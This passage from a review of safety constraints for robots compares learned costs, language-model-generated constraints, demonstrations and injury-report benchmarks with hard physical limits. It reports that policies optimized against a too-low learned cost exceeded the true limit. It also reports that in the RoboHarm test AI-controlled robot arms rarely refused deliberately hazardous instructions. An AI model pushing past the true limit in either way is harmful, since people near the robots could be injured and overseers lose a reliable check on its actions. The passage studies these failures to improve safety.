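These answers rank the episodes but don't give how far apart they are. Suppose the true limit is 20, nine episodes have a cost of 10 and one has a cost of 200. The average is 29, which breaks the limit. A model could rank all ten correctly by giving the nine a score of −1 and the tenth a score of 1, but its average would be −0.8, which meets the learned limit of zero. Li and colleagues address this with a *dead zone*, which pushes the scores of unsafe episodes above a positive number instead of just above zero. During training they adjust that number until the model predicts the same share of unsafe episodes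 as the labels.

The table gives true costs for policies trained in four ways.

| Task and true limit | True cost known | Plain preference model | Preference model with dead zone | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

On Goal and Button, the policies trained with the plain model roughly met their learned limit but exceeded the true limit by 35% and 27%, respectively. They also earned slightly more reward than the policies trained with the dead zone. Their true costs were probably well below those of an unconstrained learner, so this would not count as gaming under the earlier test. But it shows that optimization can push a policy past the true limit when a learned cost is too low.

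Better classification would not necessarily have prevented the violations. On Button, the plain model classified 82% of episodes correctly, yet only the model with the dead zone, which classified 80% correctly, kept the policy within the true limit. RLSF was too cautious instead, and its reward on Button was negative. Li and colleagues attribute this to labels that cover long segments.

Part of the difficulty comes from limiting an average, which depends on how bad the worst episodes were. Limiting the share of unsafe episodes would not require knowing this, because that share can be estimated from safe-or-unsafe labels alone.

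A program again provided the labels for the robot and driving tasks, using the true costs to answer 20,000 queries. Most of the episodes it judged came from an agent trained with the true cost, and no such agent would exist if people really had to discover the constraint. Li and colleagues used human labels only in a test with a small language model. In that test, the dead zone raised the win rate on harmlessness from 76.5% to 82.1%, as judged by another language model.

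### Costs written by a language model

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what hurts people, so it might write a better cost function than a busy engineer. Wang and colleagues' system gives the model descriptions of the task and the safety requirement, along with the original reward and cost functions. The model proposes several new cost functions, which are added to some that people wrote. People reject any that clearly contradict the requirement. The system trains a policy briefly with each remaining candidate, scores the results, combines the candidates in proportion to their scores and returns the combination to the model for another round.

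They tested this on one simulated task, in which a small robot had to reach a goal among stationary hazards. PPO without a cost entered a hazard about 22 times per 100 episodes. With the generated costs, this fell to between 0 and 3.9 times. One version reached the goal in only 87% of episodes, while the others always reached it.

The language model could read the original cost, and the test counted entries into the same painted zones, so the model did not have to identify what was dangerous. The system also adds the generated cost to the reward as a penalty, so it has no separate, stated limit that outsiders could check.

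### Constraints inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations can reveal a rule that an expert follows without stating. Suppose a waiter carrying a tray to a table walks around a wet patch on the floor. If the only aim were to arrive quickly, the waiter would walk straight across, so the detour is evidence of a constraint.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) turns this reasoning into a procedure that alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to maximize a known reward under the current estimate of the constraint, then revises the estimate to penalize states that the policy visits and the expert does not. After enough rounds, the policy should rarely visit states the expert would avoid.

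The inference depends on knowing the expert's reward. If the waiter was avoiding a talkative customer, the method would mark a dry floor as dangerous. It also can't find a danger that the expert had no reason to approach. An expert usually leaves a margin, so the danger begins somewhere between the expert's path and the shorter path. Putting the boundary at the expert's path keeps this margin, but putting it closer to the danger lets an optimizer remove some of it.

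*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations. Its own method needs only safe demonstrations, which matters when an unsafe one could injure someone. In the experiments, the method inferred constraints from generated demonstrations for a simulated wheeled vehicle, a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. When a program generates demonstrations that respect a known constraint, a method that recovers the constraint is again learning a proxy for harm. Human experts would provide better evidence about harm, but Chirra and colleagues note that people may struggle to demonstrate a task for a robot whose body differs from their own.

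### The same motion with a sponge or a knife

A speed cap or forbidden zone is usually the same whatever the robot is holding. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a real robot arm a safety filter that depends on what the arm is holding. Cameras produce a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene. For each object on the map, the system queries the language model GPT-4o about which positions would be unsafe for the held object, whether the arm should approach with extra caution and whether the gripper may rotate. The space above a laptop becomes a forbidden zone when the gripper holds a cup of water, but not when it holds a dry sponge.

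The answers become ordinary geometric limits. In one demonstration, extra caution reduced the maximum speed for approaching a boundary to a quarter of its usual value. The constraint is therefore still a physical proxy, but the language model selects it to suit the situation.

Brunke and colleagues compared this filter with one that only prevented collisions, in 40 runs with each. A person steered the arm by remote control. Under the collision-only filter, the arm broke a constraint in 42% of time steps when it carried water near a laptop and books, and in 31% when it carried a knife near balloons and a paper towel. The new filter reduced both figures to zero. In a small user study, people using it also completed more bottle deliveries per hour, 132 instead of 120.

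The zero covers only breaches of constraints that the system generated, so it would not include a danger that GPT-4o missed. A separate test compared the model's answers with just over 50 correct constraints. With one question per prompt, GPT-4o found 99% of them, but 40% of the constraints it proposed were unnecessary. Erring toward too many constraints is sensible for a robot that carries water over electronics. But Brunke and colleagues had adjusted the prompt until its accuracy on this kind of data was good enough, and even a perfect score on 50 cases would be consistent with a miss rate of about 6%.

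A constraint stated in words can also be reduced to a simple distance. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trained filters that take written constraints for three simulated tasks. In one, an arm must pick up coloured blocks in the right order, and the formula for failure depends only on how far the arm's tip is from the correct block. Accepting written constraints makes the filter flexible, but this task measures whether the arm follows an instruction and involves no harm.

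### Learning from injury reports

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks relate more closely to real injuries. The first version accompanied *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which studied "constitutions", or written rules for a robot's behaviour. Automatic revisions to one generated constitution raised its alignment rate on the benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%.

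Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, built the second version partly from reports from emergency departments at about 100 US hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a grandmother's pill in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, rate its severity and predict the effect of a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother. Five people answered the same questions about each scenario, and Jindal and colleagues dropped the scenarios on which the five disagreed too much. This makes the answers more reliable but removes some of the scenarios that are hardest to judge.

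The best models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury in 92% of written scenarios, but their top score for judging how an action would change the risk was only 74%. A robot has to make that second judgment before it moves. Scores also fell when the models were given videos instead of text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

Another part of the benchmark gave models a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asked them to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle. The models broke the rule in 39% to 75% of cases. After additional training on 200 examples, with a penalty for pointing to a forbidden object, one model broke the rule less often than any of the others. A load sensor and a few lines of code would enforce a weight limit more reliably, though they would not help a robot choose what to pick up.

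Newer models do better. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* reports that the model Google DeepMind (2026) released in April beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written tasks based on injury reports and by 10% on video tasks. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) lists safety among the improvements in the company's November model. But in a model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google DeepMind (2026) tells users not to rely on its robotics models for work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which, taken literally, excludes much housework.

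A model may also recognize a danger without refusing to cause it. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, a September 2026 test in which three AI models controlled real two-armed robots and received five deliberately hazardous instructions. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the instruction, so these figures don't show how often the robots would have hurt someone. They do suggest that a model's knowledge of injuries is not a sufficient safeguard.

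### What each kind of constraint does better

| | Hand-written physical limit | Learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Dangers the designer listed | Dangers that appear in the labels, demonstrations or the model's training data, including some that depend on context |
| Checking | A sensor can show whether the robot kept to the limit | Testers can try only a sample of situations |
| Labels | None, although placing the limit well takes injury data | Thousands to millions in the simulated studies |
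| Under optimization | The learner runs to a known edge | The learner may also move to wherever the learned cost is too low |

The best argument for learning constraints is that it can cover cases nobody could list in advance. Nobody could write a rule for every pair of objects in a kitchen, but Brunke and colleagues' filter didn't need such a list to stop a learned policy from putting a metal cup in a microwave. But learning from people also carries over their blind spots. Someone watching a video can't see how hard a gripper is squeezing, and human judges thought the simulated claw was grasping an object when it was only hovering in front of it.

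Hand-written limits are much easier to check than learned ones, because an inspector can measure a robot's speed and compare it with the cap. A learned limit of zero on an average score has no physical unit, so an inspector would have to trust the model or label many episodes again. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than one danger in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 dangerous cases with no misses.

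One advantage of learned constraints under optimization is that new labels can correct them during training. Chirra and colleagues explain that the policy goes where the learned cost is too low, which lets the evaluator label the mistake, but stays away from places where the cost is too high, so those mistakes may remain. Continued labelling therefore tends to correct the more dangerous errors. In Li and colleagues' Goal task, a model trained only on old labels led to a true cost of 22.7, over the limit of 20, and adding new labels reduced it to 18.5. This correction ends when labelling stops, usually before the robot is used around the public.

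### A hard limit under a learned judgement

A designer can use both kinds of constraint. Brunke and colleagues' filter already enforces limits on collisions, joint angles and joint speeds alongside the rules from the language model, so a wrong answer about a laptop can't switch those limits off. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* illustrates safety in a similar way, with layers that keep a hazard from becoming an accident. For speed, the arrangement can be as simple as

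v ≤ min(v_hard, v_learned).

When a learned judgement is combined with a hard speed limit, it can slow the robot down but never raise its speed above the limit. The combined rule permits only what both rules permit, so the worst harm it permits is no greater than under either rule alone. Actual harm could still rise if the extra restriction pushed the robot towards a danger that neither rule covers.

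The injury measurements show why a speed cap and learned judgement complement each other. At 0.25 metres per second, an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy, well below the level at which edged tools began to cut pigs' feet. A cap at that speed would protect people from most light blows even if the learned judgement failed completely. But the test with silicone showed that it would not protect them from a kitchen knife, so the robot also has to recognize when it is holding one.

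Obeying the hard limit must almost never be a mistake. A cap on braking, like the one in Uber's test car, would keep the car from braking hard enough to avoid a crash, even when the danger had been judged correctly. A rule that cuts the power whenever the learned model detects danger could make a humanoid robot fall on someone.

The layers can also fail together. If the learned judgement misses one danger in 100 and a hard limit fails to contain one in 20, both would fail in one case in 2,000, provided the failures are independent. They are not independent if both layers use the same camera and a person under the car is outside its view. A force sensor or a mechanical stop would complement a vision model better than a second rule based on the same images.

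Designers also have to decide how to handle objects the model doesn't recognize. A filter that applies the knife rules only to objects identified as knives will treat an unfamiliar blade as harmless. A safer default is to treat every object as sharp until the model classifies it as not sharp with high confidence, though the robot will then sometimes carry a sponge as carefully as a knife.
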